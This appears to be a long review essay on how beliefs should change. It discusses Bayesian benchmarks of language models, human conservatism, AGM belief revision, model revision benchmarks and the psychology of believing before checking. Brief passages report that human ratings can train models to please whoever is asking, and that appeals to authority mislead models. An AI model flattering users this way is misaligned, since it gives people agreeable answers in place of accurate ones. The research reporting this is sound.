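observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Each P is the probability that the model gives to a string of words in a given conversation. Let c₁ be the statement that cakes bake at 450 °F, c₂ the statement that they bake at 350 °F, and x a remark that a cake was still raw after half an hour at 350 °F. If the model gives the remark four times the probability after c₁ that it gives after c₂, the expected update is log 4. If the remark moves the model's odds of c₁ to c₂ from 1:9 to 2:9, the observed update is only log 2.

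The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over many such cases. Like Smolin and Wilder's test, it measures coherence, not accuracy. It also doesn't measure whether updates are the right size, so a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect 1. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Imran and colleagues found partial coherence, which improved in larger models.

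Samanta and colleagues measured the size of the step directly, in Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. Each model saw 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and had to predict the next flip after each one. The researchers compared the probability each model gave to "heads" with the Bayesian probability. After 10 heads in 40 flips, for example, the Bayesian probability is 11/42, or 0.26.

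The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But small models' predictions tended to stay too close to 0.5, and large models' often went much too far towards 0 or 1. Small models could also give visibly different predictions when they got all the flips in one prompt, though this gap shrank as the models got larger.

Some of the overshooting may come from the wording of the question. The prompt said "Predict the next flip" and offered heads or tails. Someone who is sure that a coin lands tails three times in four should answer "tails" every time, because that is the best single guess. A large model that puts nearly all its probability on "tails" may be choosing its answer in the same way, and its credence could still be 0.75. Asking for the coin's bias as a number would help to show whether the model's credence is too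 high.

The results of another of their tasks are harder to explain away. The models saw a stranger's ratings of 50 films, with the titles hidden, and had to say which of four types of viewer the person was and how that person would rate one more film. The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the Bayesian one, from 0 for a perfect match to 100 for no overlap. Some distance was inevitable because the Bayesian calculation had more detailed information about the types than the models did. Between the smallest Llama model and the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the type of viewer but rose from 28 to 53 for the next rating. The largest model was better at identifying the type of viewer, but its predictions were further from what that identification implied.

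Something similar happened when patients described their symptoms. Some exaggerated and others played things down, so "worst pain ever" could mean an emergency or an anxious person with a minor complaint. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.8 to the patient's true reporting style, but they did not reliably correct for it when judging how urgent the case was. Several did better once the researchers added each model's own guess about the patient to the prompt.

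This matters for the cake claim. A Bayesian who has decided that a speaker exaggerates will discount what the speaker says next. These models could identify the speaker correctly but fail to discount the claim, and so misjudge whether it is true.

### How people depart from the rule

Samanta and colleagues modelled their benchmark on a task that Ward Edwards and other psychologists gave people in the 1960s. One bag holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another holds 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant then estimates how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

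Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue one divides them by 7/3, so four red chips cancel four blue ones and the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97. Edwards wrote in 1968 that people typically answer between 0.7 and 0.8. They adjust their estimates in the right direction but by far too little, which he called conservatism.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets out some of the formulas that economists and psychologists have for this. In one, the person's new credence is a weighted average of the old credence and the Bayesian answer. Someone who says 0.75 in the chip problem has given the old credence, 0.5, a weight of about 47%. Another formula, due to Grether, raises the prior odds to one power and the strength of the evidence to another, then multiplies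 the two. An answer of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, which is about the strength of the evidence, 30, raised to the power 0.32, so the chips counted for about a third of what they should have.

The formulas give different results for very strong evidence. With a fixed mixture, no single batch of chips could take this person above about 0.77, while with Grether's formula enough chips would bring her close to certainty. Grether's formula can also describe the opposite fault, reading too much into the evidence, by using a power above 1. In these terms, the small models in the coin task resemble Edwards's subjects. The large ones, if their answers express credences, have a fault that those subjects did not.

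People's beliefs also depend on the order in which they receive evidence, which makes no difference under Bayes' rule. Multiplying the odds by 3 and then dividing by 3 gives the same result as dividing first. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn explained this order effect in 1992 with a model in which each piece of evidence moves a person part of the way towards certainty or towards disbelief. Suppose a person starts at 0.5 and each piece moves her half of the remaining distance. Evidence for the claim takes her to 0.75, and evidence against it then takes her down to 0.375. In the reverse order she goes to 0.25 and then up to 0.625. The second piece has more effect because the first leaves more distance for it to cover. People who give an opinion after every piece of mixed evidence tend to show this recency effect, while those who answer only once at the end may give more weight to what came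 first.

Cheng and colleagues tested six models for order effects: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and split each into separate pieces of evidence. After each of three rounds, a model playing the court decided whether to convict. The strongest evidence of guilt came first in one condition and last in the other.

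Cheng and colleagues report that all six models convicted more often when the evidence for guilt came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule. They call this a primacy bias, in which early impressions lead the model to discount later evidence. If they are right, this is the opposite of the recency effect that Hogarth and Einhorn would expect in people who give a verdict every round. But only the verdicts after the third round test for primacy, because before then models given the evidence in different orders have read different evidence and should disagree. Cheng and colleagues also found that conviction rates dropped sharply when weaker evidence followed strong evidence. That drop is not in itself a fault, and it shows that the later evidence had some effect on the verdicts.

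The effect seems to extend beyond verdicts. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play simple games over many rounds against an opponent whose strategy they had to work out. Probes read an estimate of that strategy from each model's activations. These estimates were usually more accurate than the models' answers when asked about the strategy. But the first and most recent rounds influenced the estimates too much, and the updates strayed further from Bayes' rule as a game went on. Sobotka and colleagues warn that by "belief" they mean only what a probe can extract, so the models may never have used these estimates.

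### One problem for people and models

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem about a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Participants first estimate how likely it is that the man is the doctor. They are then told, for example, that the woman has recently performed surgery, and they estimate how likely it is that she is the doctor. Each participant also estimates what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers can calculate the answer that Bayes' rule requires given that participant's own estimates. Each model completed 420 sessions, and the human answers came from 294 people in a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues.

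Both people and the models gave answers close to those their own estimates implied, but their estimates differed. Many people thought that a few nurses perform surgery. Someone who estimates that 5% of nurses and 60% of doctors do, and who starts with odds of 1:2 that the woman is the doctor, should end at odds of 6:1, or a probability of 0.86. The models said in at least 99% of sessions that no nurses perform surgery. On that estimate, a woman who performs surgery must be the doctor, so any answer below 100% is too low.

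Claude's answers depended on whether it had already written this estimate down. When the question about percentages came first, Claude gave exactly 100% in all 210 sessions. When that question came last, its typical answer was 95%. The order of the questions also had a large effect on GPT-4o and a smaller one on people. In a second problem, about a pilot and a flight attendant, the order changed the models' answers but not people's. A person's opinion of what nurses do seems to influence her answer whether or not she has just stated it, while Claude apparently made full use of its opinion only once the words were in its context.

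Vitali and Banaji also asked people and models to judge a stranger who says that, of a man and a woman who have both performed surgery, the man is more likely to be a doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, people typically rated this remark 3 or 4 on qualities such as accuracy and fairness. GPT-4o typically gave it a 2 and Claude a 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just relied on the same kind of statistics about men and women themselves. The charge doesn't hold for accuracy, at least. If no nurse ever performs surgery, then both the man and the woman are certainly doctors, and the stranger is wrong. A model whose own figures imply this should rate the remark as inaccurate. This reasoning doesn't justify low accuracy ratings from people who thought that some nurses perform surgery.

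## Which logical rules a change of belief should follow, and whether they bind a model

Bayes' rule determines how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. A baker has a different problem if she believes outright that cakes bake at 350 °F and then becomes convinced that they bake at 450 °F. She has to work out which of the beliefs that depend on the old figure to give up. The dominant theory of how to do this is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

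### Adding, removing and revising

AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it, but no one believes all the consequences of their beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives the philosopher Isaac Levi's answer that the set describes what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they have thought of it.

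The theory has three operations. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever would contradict it. If K is the original set of beliefs, p the new claim and ¬p its denial, then a revision is a contraction followed by an expansion:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Suppose the baker is sure that cakes have only one right baking temperature. Her old figure then implies that the new one, 450 °F, is wrong. If she relied on expansion alone, adding the new figure without removing anything, she would believe both that cakes bake at 450 °F and that they don't. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence in the language, so she would be committed to all of them. To avoid this, she first has to remove whatever implies that the new figure is wrong.

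| What she believed | What happens when she accepts 450 °F |
|---|---|
| Cakes bake at 350 °F | Must go |
| Her cookbook gives 350 °F for cakes | May stay if she stops trusting the book's temperatures |
| Her cookbook's temperatures are right | May stay if she decides she misread the book |
| Baking paper is safe up to 425 °F | May stay |
| Baking paper is safe for baking cakes | Must go if the 425 °F limit stays |
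| Her oven reaches 500 °F | May stay |

Logic rules out keeping both of her beliefs about the cookbook but doesn't determine which to give up. AGM's method is to find the largest parts of her old beliefs that are compatible with the new claim, select the best of these, and keep only the beliefs that all the selected parts share. If she read the page this morning, she will probably doubt that the book is right before she doubts that she read it correctly. If neither belief seems more worth keeping, she gives up both. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their value in inquiry, which he called entrenchment, and giving up the least entrenched first. A person would then usually give up a report of a single fact before a law of nature.

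Revisions of this kind are exactly those that satisfy six conditions, called postulates. Closure requires the new set of beliefs to include its own consequences, and Success requires it to include the new claim. Inclusion allows it to contain only what follows from the old beliefs and the new claim together. Vacuity requires the baker to give up nothing if the claim doesn't conflict with her beliefs. Consistency requires the new set to be free of contradictions, unless the claim contradicts itself. Extensionality requires two logically equivalent claims to have the same effect.

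These postulates allow someone to lose beliefs that have nothing to do with the new claim. A baker who accepted 450 °F and lost every unrelated belief, including her own address, would satisfy all six. Parikh (1999) and others have proposed further postulates to protect unrelated beliefs.

### Refusing a claim

Success is the most controversial of the six rules, because it requires the baker to believe whatever anyone tells her. One can read AGM more charitably as a theory of what to do after she has decided to believe something, but then it doesn't cover how she decides.

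Sven Ove Hansson and others have developed versions that include it. They call this non-prioritised revision, because the new claim no longer takes automatic priority over old beliefs. In semi-revision, the baker adds the claim to what she believes, notices the contradiction, and restores consistency by giving up whichever side has less epistemic value. That may be the new claim. In Makinson's screened revision, some core beliefs are immune, and she refuses any claim that contradicts them. Credibility-limited revision starts from a set C of claims that she would find credible:

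K ? p = K * p if p is in C, and K ? p = K if it is not

She can also accept only part of a claim, which is called selective revision. If she hears that all cakes bake at 450 °F, she might accept only that her friend's cakes do.

These rules permit resistance. A professional baker who hears the 450 °F claim and keeps his beliefs unchanged has followed them correctly if the claim lies outside C. But the formula doesn't specify what belongs in C. A dogmatist who counted only what he already believed as credible would also satisfy it, and he would never learn anything. To distinguish him from the baker, we need an account of evidence, such as the Bayesian one.

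Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built a rule of this kind around a language model. A program stores the model's answers, each with a confidence score. When a user corrects a stored answer, the program accepts the correction if the score is below 0.75 or if a separate collection of documents supports the correction. Otherwise it keeps the old answer. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, the program accepted 44% of true corrections to stored answers and 15% of false ones. Cochinescu points out that a user can overwrite any answer with a low score, even when the documents contradict the correction. Also, the program makes the decision, so the resistance comes from it rather than from the model.

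### Whether the rules apply to a model

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether standards of rationality apply to a language model. Such standards apply to a person, who falls short of them if her beliefs contradict each other, but not to a toaster, which therefore can't be irrational.

Hofweber and colleagues base their answer on what a model's internal states are for. Truth is the standard for belief, so a woman who falsely believes that she is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but she makes none if she only imagines it. The standard for a model that has only been through pre-training is how well it matches the statistics of its training text. An internal state that helps with this is working properly even if it represents something false, so they conclude that it is not a belief.

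They make a similar argument about consistency. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, so their beliefs about it should contain none. But models learn from text that is full of contradictions, and a model that learned that text faithfully would reproduce them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can change this. If the ratings partly reward truthfulness, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true. Contradictory states can't all be true, so a norm of consistency then applies to the model as it does to a person. Hofweber and colleagues think that perception, for instance through a camera, and pre-training on text selected for its truth might also have this effect.

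They extend the argument to credences, which they measure by asking the model whether a claim is the case. They add up the probabilities of all the ways it could say yes, do the same for no, and ignore every other reply:

credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a model has a 0.3 probability of saying yes about 450 °F, 0.5 of saying no and 0.2 of dodging the question, its credence is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375. Hofweber and colleagues note that this measure captures only the belief a model reveals, and would fail for a model that could lie. Compliance with a user would distort the measure in the same way.

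The formula doesn't guarantee that the credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1. Suppose they are 0.7 for "cakes bake at 450 °F" and 0.6 for "cakes don't bake at 450 °F". The Brier score penalises squared errors, which here add up to 0.45 if the claim is true and 0.65 if it is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate either way. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences like this, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are. Anything that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to be coherent.

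Fine-tuning adds to pre-training without cancelling it, so a chatbot that contradicts itself may be failing to be coherent, or it may have correctly learned from people who disagree with each other. Hofweber and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell which is happening in present models.

A model can learn contradictory beliefs from authors who are each consistent. Suppose three bakers write about cakes. The first thinks that cakes bake at 450 °F, that baking paper burns at 450 °F, and therefore that cakes burn their paper. The second agrees about the cakes but thinks the paper is safe, and the third agrees about the paper but thinks cakes bake at 350 °F, so both deny that cakes burn their paper. All three are consistent, but a model that adopted the majority view on each point would believe that cakes bake at 450 °F and that paper burns at 450 °F, and deny that cakes burn their paper.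 DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* describes early experiments in which models formed inconsistent views in this way. Training the models on their own written inferences removed much of the inconsistency.

Another reason for doubt is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. Raters also reward answers they like. If a model's states have the function of pleasing whoever is asking, they can serve that function without being consistent between users who disagree. So the argument shows that coherence norms bind a model to the extent that its training selected for truth, which human ratings only partly guarantee.

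So far this concerns beliefs at a single moment. Hofweber and colleagues don't think norms for changing beliefs over time, such as Bayes' rule, apply to present models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. People get evidence by observing things and by learning from others in conversation. Their argument about evidence has held up less well than the rest, because a user's claim in a prompt looks a lot like something learned in conversation, and a model that runs code and reads the output has something close to observation.

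### Editing a single fact

When an engineer alters a model's weights so that it answers "450", Hofweber and colleagues don't count the change as rational updating, because the model isn't responding to a reason. The demand for consistency still applies to the edited model.

This makes it hard to say what a good edit is. Suppose Anna and Ben both believe that cakes and cupcakes bake at 350 °F. Anna learned the two temperatures separately, while Ben learned the one for cakes and was told that cupcakes bake at the same temperature. If both then accept that cakes bake at 450 °F, Anna will still believe that cupcakes bake at 350 °F, but Ben will now believe that they bake at 450 °F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example with the same structure, about how a politician will vote.

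An engineer who edits a model's figure for cakes can check its answer about cupcakes, but she usually can't tell whether that answer depended on the edited figure, so she doesn't know whether it should change. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* introduced graphs of the connections between a model's beliefs, which could help with this. It also recommended judging editing methods by whether they correct a model's mistakes, a harder test than earlier work used.

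Hase and colleagues (2024) tried to separate a model's own failures from the contradictions in its training text. They trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. According to Hofweber and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, the model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. But existing methods for changing the model's beliefs afterwards fell far short of what an ideal Bayesian would do.

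### Testing models against the postulates

A reasoner should revise its beliefs when new information requires it and otherwise keep them. In *Belief Revision*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) tested about 30 models and found that those good at revising a conclusion when new premises called for it often did worse when no revision was necessary.

*AGM-Bench* tests whether seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025, follow the postulates on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. All seven usually accepted the new claim (Success) and avoided contradictions (Consistency), but they systematically violated Inclusion and failed to keep unrelated beliefs stable.

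The good result on Success is less impressive than it looks, because a model that agreed with everyone would get it too. The failure with unrelated beliefs is more worrying, even though the six AGM postulates don't forbid it, because a person who forgot her address on learning about cakes would be in serious trouble. (*AGM-Bench* calls the stability of unrelated beliefs Preservation, but *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015) gives that as another name for Vacuity.)

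*AGM-Bench* also tests series of revisions, for which Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed extra postulates in 1997. One of them implies that a person who is told 450 °F, and then told that this is wrong, should end up with the same beliefs as if she had heard only the correction. The models often failed to do this. They held on to retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The two reasoning models handled a single revision better than ordinary chat models but got worse faster over a series.

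### Recognising a reason and ignoring it

In reasoning that philosophers call defeasible, new information can require someone to give up a conclusion while keeping every premise. Suppose a baker assumes that a cake bakes at 350 °F because most cakes do. Then she learns that it is a thin sponge for a Swiss roll, which needs a hotter oven. She drops her conclusion about this cake but still believes that most cakes bake at 350 °F.

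*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests how models change their beliefs in 900 conversations about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so that the models can't answer from memory. Each conversation sets out general rules and a hypothesis, then adds one fact at a time. After every fact, the model says whether the hypothesis holds. Some conversations involve default rules, which apply unless there is an exception. Others involve inheritance, where members of a category share its properties unless something blocks them.

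Sadhu and colleagues looked at turns where the model had just said yes. They compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the hypothesis with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. They interpret the difference as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it.

| Model | Gap with default rules (percentage points) | Gap with inheritance (percentage points) |
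|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | −1 | 31 |

With default rules, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer on only 3.5% of the turns where a new fact defeated its previous answer. The models also had to say whether each fact strengthened or weakened the hypothesis, and some often got this right while getting the main question wrong. GPT-5-mini correctly said "weakened" on 95.4% of the defeating turns but answered the main question correctly on only 20.3%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

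The results depend on the procedure, though. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of each fact before asking about the hypothesis, the gap for Gemma 4 26B-A4B rose from −1 to 26 points, and most of the models they retested became much worse at labelling the defeating facts. The gap nearly closed when Qwen3-32B reasoned before answering, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons, had one of the largest gaps.

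"Confirmation bias" may also be the wrong name for this gap. A model should keep its answer of yes after a supporting fact and change it after a defeating one, so a model that tended to repeat its last answer, whatever it was, would show the same gap without favouring evidence that supports its view. Some models did tend to keep their initial answer. GPT-5.1 kept it in 43% of the default-rule sequences in which the right answer changed, compared with 2% for GPT-5-mini. Sadhu and colleagues tested no people, so the results don't show whether people would do better on the same conversations.

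### When to change, keep or ignore

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the BeliefTrack benchmark, in which the right set of beliefs is known at every step. In one of its two tasks, the model sees triples of numbers labelled as fitting or not fitting a hidden rule, and has to list the candidate rules consistent with those labels. Suppose there are three candidates: the numbers ascend, their sum is more than 10, and the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5. If (4, 5, 6) fits the hidden rule, all three candidates remain. If (3, 8, 1) doesn't fit, the sum rule is eliminated, because those numbers add up to 12 and the rule would have accepted them.

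If (2, 3, 4) also fits, the model should keep both remaining candidates. If it is told that (3, 8, 1) did fit after all, it should reject both and bring back the rule about the sum. If someone merely insists on an answer or claims authority, the model should ignore that. The other task has the same structure, but the model has to work out which faults in an electrical circuit are consistent with a series of readings.

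In the number task, Qwen3.5-9B failed to keep its beliefs in 47% of cases, failed to update them in 60%, and let irrelevant remarks mislead it in 83.7%. In the circuit task, the figures were 43.2%, 62.7% and 95.4%. The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 97 to 99% of the time on every measure in both tasks. The scoring is strict because a model gets three attempts at each case and fails the case if any attempt fails. A model that failed 20% of independent attempts would fail 49% of cases. In a pilot study with irrelevant remarks, the larger models Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had error rates between 20% and 46.7%.

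Telling the models to track the evidence carefully helped only sometimes, and it raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of failed updates in the number task from 60% to 69%. Training worked much better. Xu and colleagues rewarded the model according to how closely its list matched the right one. After training on the number task, its three failure rates fell to 6%, 8% and 18.6% on that task, and to 20%, 21.4% and 34.9% on the circuit task, which it had not trained on. The training contained no irrelevant remarks, so the model seems to have learned to resist them by learning to follow the evidence.

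Appeals to authority misled the untrained models most. In BeliefTrack such appeals are always noise, because the task's rules fix in advance what counts as evidence, much as the set C does in credibility-limited revision. Outside the benchmark, a user who says she has baked professionally for twenty years gives a model some reason to trust her about oven temperatures. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out too much could stop responding to legitimate corrections.

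## Whether people believe a claim before they check it

In credibility-limited revision, a person screens a claim before it changes any of her beliefs. This assumes that she can understand the claim without already believing it. Most people would say they do this often. A woman whose friend tells her that cakes bake at 450 °F thinks about how reliable the friend is, remembers her cookbook, and decides whether to believe the claim. Since 1990, some psychologists have argued that she first believes her friend, if only for a moment, and doubts the claim afterwards.

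### Two ways to run a library

Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, named the two possibilities after philosophers. On the Cartesian model, after Descartes, the mind first represents an idea without taking it to be true or false, and then assesses it and either accepts or rejects it. On the Spinozan model, understanding an idea already means representing it as true. If the idea turns out to be false, the person has to go back and change the representation, which takes effort. If it turns out to be true, she has nothing more to do. (By "accepting" an idea they mean this initial belief, and not Cohen's policy of using a claim as a premise.)

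In one analogy, the mind is a library with a few million books, most of them nonfiction. A Cartesian librarian reads each new book and gives it a red tag if it is fiction and a blue tag if it isn't, so a book without a tag is one she hasn't read. A Spinozan librarian saves work by tagging only the fiction, so she takes a new novel for nonfiction until she has read and tagged it.

Both librarians are right about every book they have had time to read, so you can't tell from their finished judgments which system they use. To find out, Gilbert and colleagues needed to give the librarian a novel and distract her before she could tag it. The Cartesian would then say that she didn't know what the book was, and the Spinozan would call it nonfiction.

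The labels are loose as history. Steinberg, writing on Spinoza's moral psychology, refers to the "so-called" Spinozan theory and traces it to Gilbert's work.

### A word, a verdict and a tone

In the first experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas thought they were learning words of Hopi, a Native American language. A screen showed statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor" for eight seconds each. The supposed Hopi words were nonsense, so the students couldn't use what they already knew to judge the statements. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end, they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

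| Answer at the end | Without the tone | With the tone |
|---|---|---|
| True statement, called true | 55% | 58% |
| True statement, called false | 22% | 17% |
| False statement, called false | 55% | 35% |
| False statement, called true | 21% | 33% |

The tone harmed memory only for the false statements, as the Spinozan model predicts. The students don't seem to have just guessed "true" when they had forgotten a statement. Gilbert and colleagues included statements in the test that the students had never seen, and the students called 8% of them false and only 3% true.

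The evidence is thin, though. Each student heard the tone after only two false statements, so the figure of 35% rests on about 70 answers. Wrong answers of "true" rose from 21% to 33%, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Correct answers fell by 20 percentage points, 8 more than that rise accounts for. Those 8 points presumably went mostly to "no information" and "never seen", which are closer to what the Cartesian librarian would say.

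A second experiment tested whether a warning helps. Women saw the faces of 16 smiling men and learned, either just before or just after each face, whether the man was really happy. When a tone distracted them, they correctly remembered 35% of the false smiles, compared with 65% without the tone, but did no worse on the genuine ones. Knowing in advance that a smile was false made no detectable difference. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people may be unable to start from doubt even when they have reason to. But each of the 18 women in the analysis saw just one false smile with both a warning and a tone, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

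In the third experiment, students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, such as that it has white fur. They then either judged further statements or read them as fast as possible. Speed-reading a false statement ("Glarks have brown fur") lowered their accuracy from 83% to 76% when they judged it about ten seconds later. The tendency for repeated claims to seem truer can't fully explain this drop, because students who had judged the statement the first time did better on it the second time.

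### A judge looking for fives

*You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested whether people would act on false statements and not just remember them as true, by asking participants to sentence criminals. As Mandelbaum describes the procedure, participants read two crime reports that crawled across a screen. They had been told that statements in black were true and those in red were false. For some participants, the false statements made the crime look worse; for others, more excusable. Digits crawled along beneath the text, and half the participants had to press a button whenever they saw a 5.

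Participants who could ignore the digits recommended about 7 years in prison when the false statements made the crime look worse and about 6 when they excused it, a difference that was not significant. Those who had to watch for fives recommended about 11 years when the statements made the crime look worse and under 6 when they excused it. The false statements also changed how dangerous and how likeable these participants thought the criminal was.

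So the distracted participants reasoned from false statements they had read in red. A Cartesian could still argue that they did not believe each statement as they read it. They may have understood it, taken no view of it, and failed to store its colour in memory. They would have come to believe it only later, when they had to choose a prison term, remembered a detail from a crime report, and assumed it was true because such details usually are.

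### Believing whatever one thinks

In *Thinking is Believing*, Mandelbaum (2014) defends a stronger theory than Gilbert's. He holds that the way our minds work makes it impossible to consider a claim without believing it, even when nobody else has asserted it. He treats belief as a matter of degree, and holds that considering a claim raises a person's confidence in it at least enough to affect what she does, given suitable desires. If she then rejects the claim, the first belief may survive alongside a stronger belief that the claim is false. She will sincerely report only the stronger belief, because people can't introspect their beliefs and instead report whatever seems reasonable to them on reflection.

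Some of Mandelbaum's best evidence comes from studies that didn't distract people with tones or digits. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard showed people 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked which note in each pair was real. They told some participants that they had done very well and others that they had done badly. Even after learning that the scores were invented, participants with high scores still thought they were better than average at the task, and those with low scores still thought they were worse. Wegner and colleagues repeated the study but told participants before they started that the scores would be false. The scores still affected how participants rated themselves, which suggests that the effect isn't only due to beliefs being hard to remove once formed. Mandelbaum argues that a habit of trusting what one hears couldn't explain this either, since people can usually drop a rule of thumb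 once they learn that it doesn't apply.

Mandelbaum also describes a thin man called Fred who sees a beer gut whenever he looks down. Fred's friends assure him that he doesn't have one, and he trusts them and says the same. Yet he turns sideways at mirrors and buys baggy shirts. Mandelbaum thinks that having the thought every day has made Fred believe he has a beer gut. An interpretationist could agree that Fred believes this, because his behaviour is easier to predict if he does.

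Someone who briefly considers the idea that dogs are made of paper infers nothing from it and treats dogs exactly as before, so it is harder to agree that she believes it. Mandelbaum replies that she rejects the idea almost at once, so it has little chance to affect what she does. He predicts that a less absurd idea, such as that all dogs carry deadly viruses, would probably make her sweat slightly when she next met a dog. Even if he is right, the sweating wouldn't show that she believed the idea, because people also sweat during horror films.

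Sweating is not enough to support Mandelbaum's theory, because he insists that a belief must be able to serve as a premise in reasoning. He cites the prison sentences that participants recommended as evidence that the states he describes can do this. But the participants who could concentrate on the crime reports recommended nearly the same sentence whichever false statements they had read. If they believed those statements for a moment, or went on believing them weakly, it had no clear effect on their reasoning. Mandelbaum claims only that his theory deserves to be taken seriously.

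### Claims that are informative when false

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in a paper called *Believe It or Not* (a title Slocum and colleagues also used), suspected that Gilbert's results depended on claims that tell people almost nothing when they are false. If a student learns that a twyrin is not a doctor, the twyrin could still be anything else, so she can only store "a twyrin is a doctor" and try to attach the word "false". But if she learns that George does not own a television, she can store something positive about him, perhaps that he is bookish.

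Twenty Princeton students saw faces paired with statements that were either true or false of the person. Sometimes a tone followed, which the students had to classify as high or low. When a statement was uninformative if false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", the tone impaired memory that it was false more than memory that it was true, as Gilbert had found. When a statement was informative if false, the tone did not impair memory for falsehood any more than memory for truth.

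In a second experiment, 16 students read a statement about a man, such as that he thinks things turn out for the best. A string of letters then flashed up, and they had to say whether it was an English word. People recognise a word faster when they already have a related idea in mind. After statements that the students knew to be true, they recognised related words such as "optimist" in 626 milliseconds on average. They took 721 milliseconds when the statement was false, and 698 when they hadn't yet learned which it was. On the Spinozan model, an unchecked statement should have had the same effect as a true one. (The students never judged such a word after an unrelated statement, so an unchecked statement may still have helped a little.)

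Mandelbaum replies that a man without a television is surprising, so the students thought about him for longer and remembered him better. On his view, the first experiment measured memory rather than belief. This may be right, but the same objection weakens his own case. Gilbert's students also had to remember a verdict, and if forgetting it doesn't count as believing the claim, the twyrin results don't show what people believed either.

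Plausibility also matters. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook false statements for true ones more often than true for false when the statements were plausible, and did the opposite when they were implausible. They have published this as a conference abstract without figures, but a reversal is hard to explain with the Spinozan model, which predicts that an interrupted person always errs towards belief. It makes more sense if people fill gaps in memory with whatever seems likely. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann also point out, in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read*, that most of the evidence for Gilbert's model comes from made-up facts, such as claims about glarks, which people have no background knowledge to reject.

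### Vigilance

Dan Sperber and six colleagues gave a more general reason for doubt in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). People depend on what others tell them, but others often gain by misleading them. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until listening stopped being worthwhile. Since people still listen, Sperber and colleagues argue that they must have ways of protecting themselves. They judge whether a speaker is competent and means well, and check whether the claim fits with what they already believe.

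Checking a claim need not be slow or deliberate. Someone walking down a busy street doesn't study every passer-by, but she quickly notices if one of them is about to walk into her. Sperber and colleagues think a listener can similarly trust a speaker tentatively, in order to work out what the speaker means, without yet believing it. The review *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* also describes processes by which people reject information spontaneously, whereas in Gilbert's model they can reject it only with effort.

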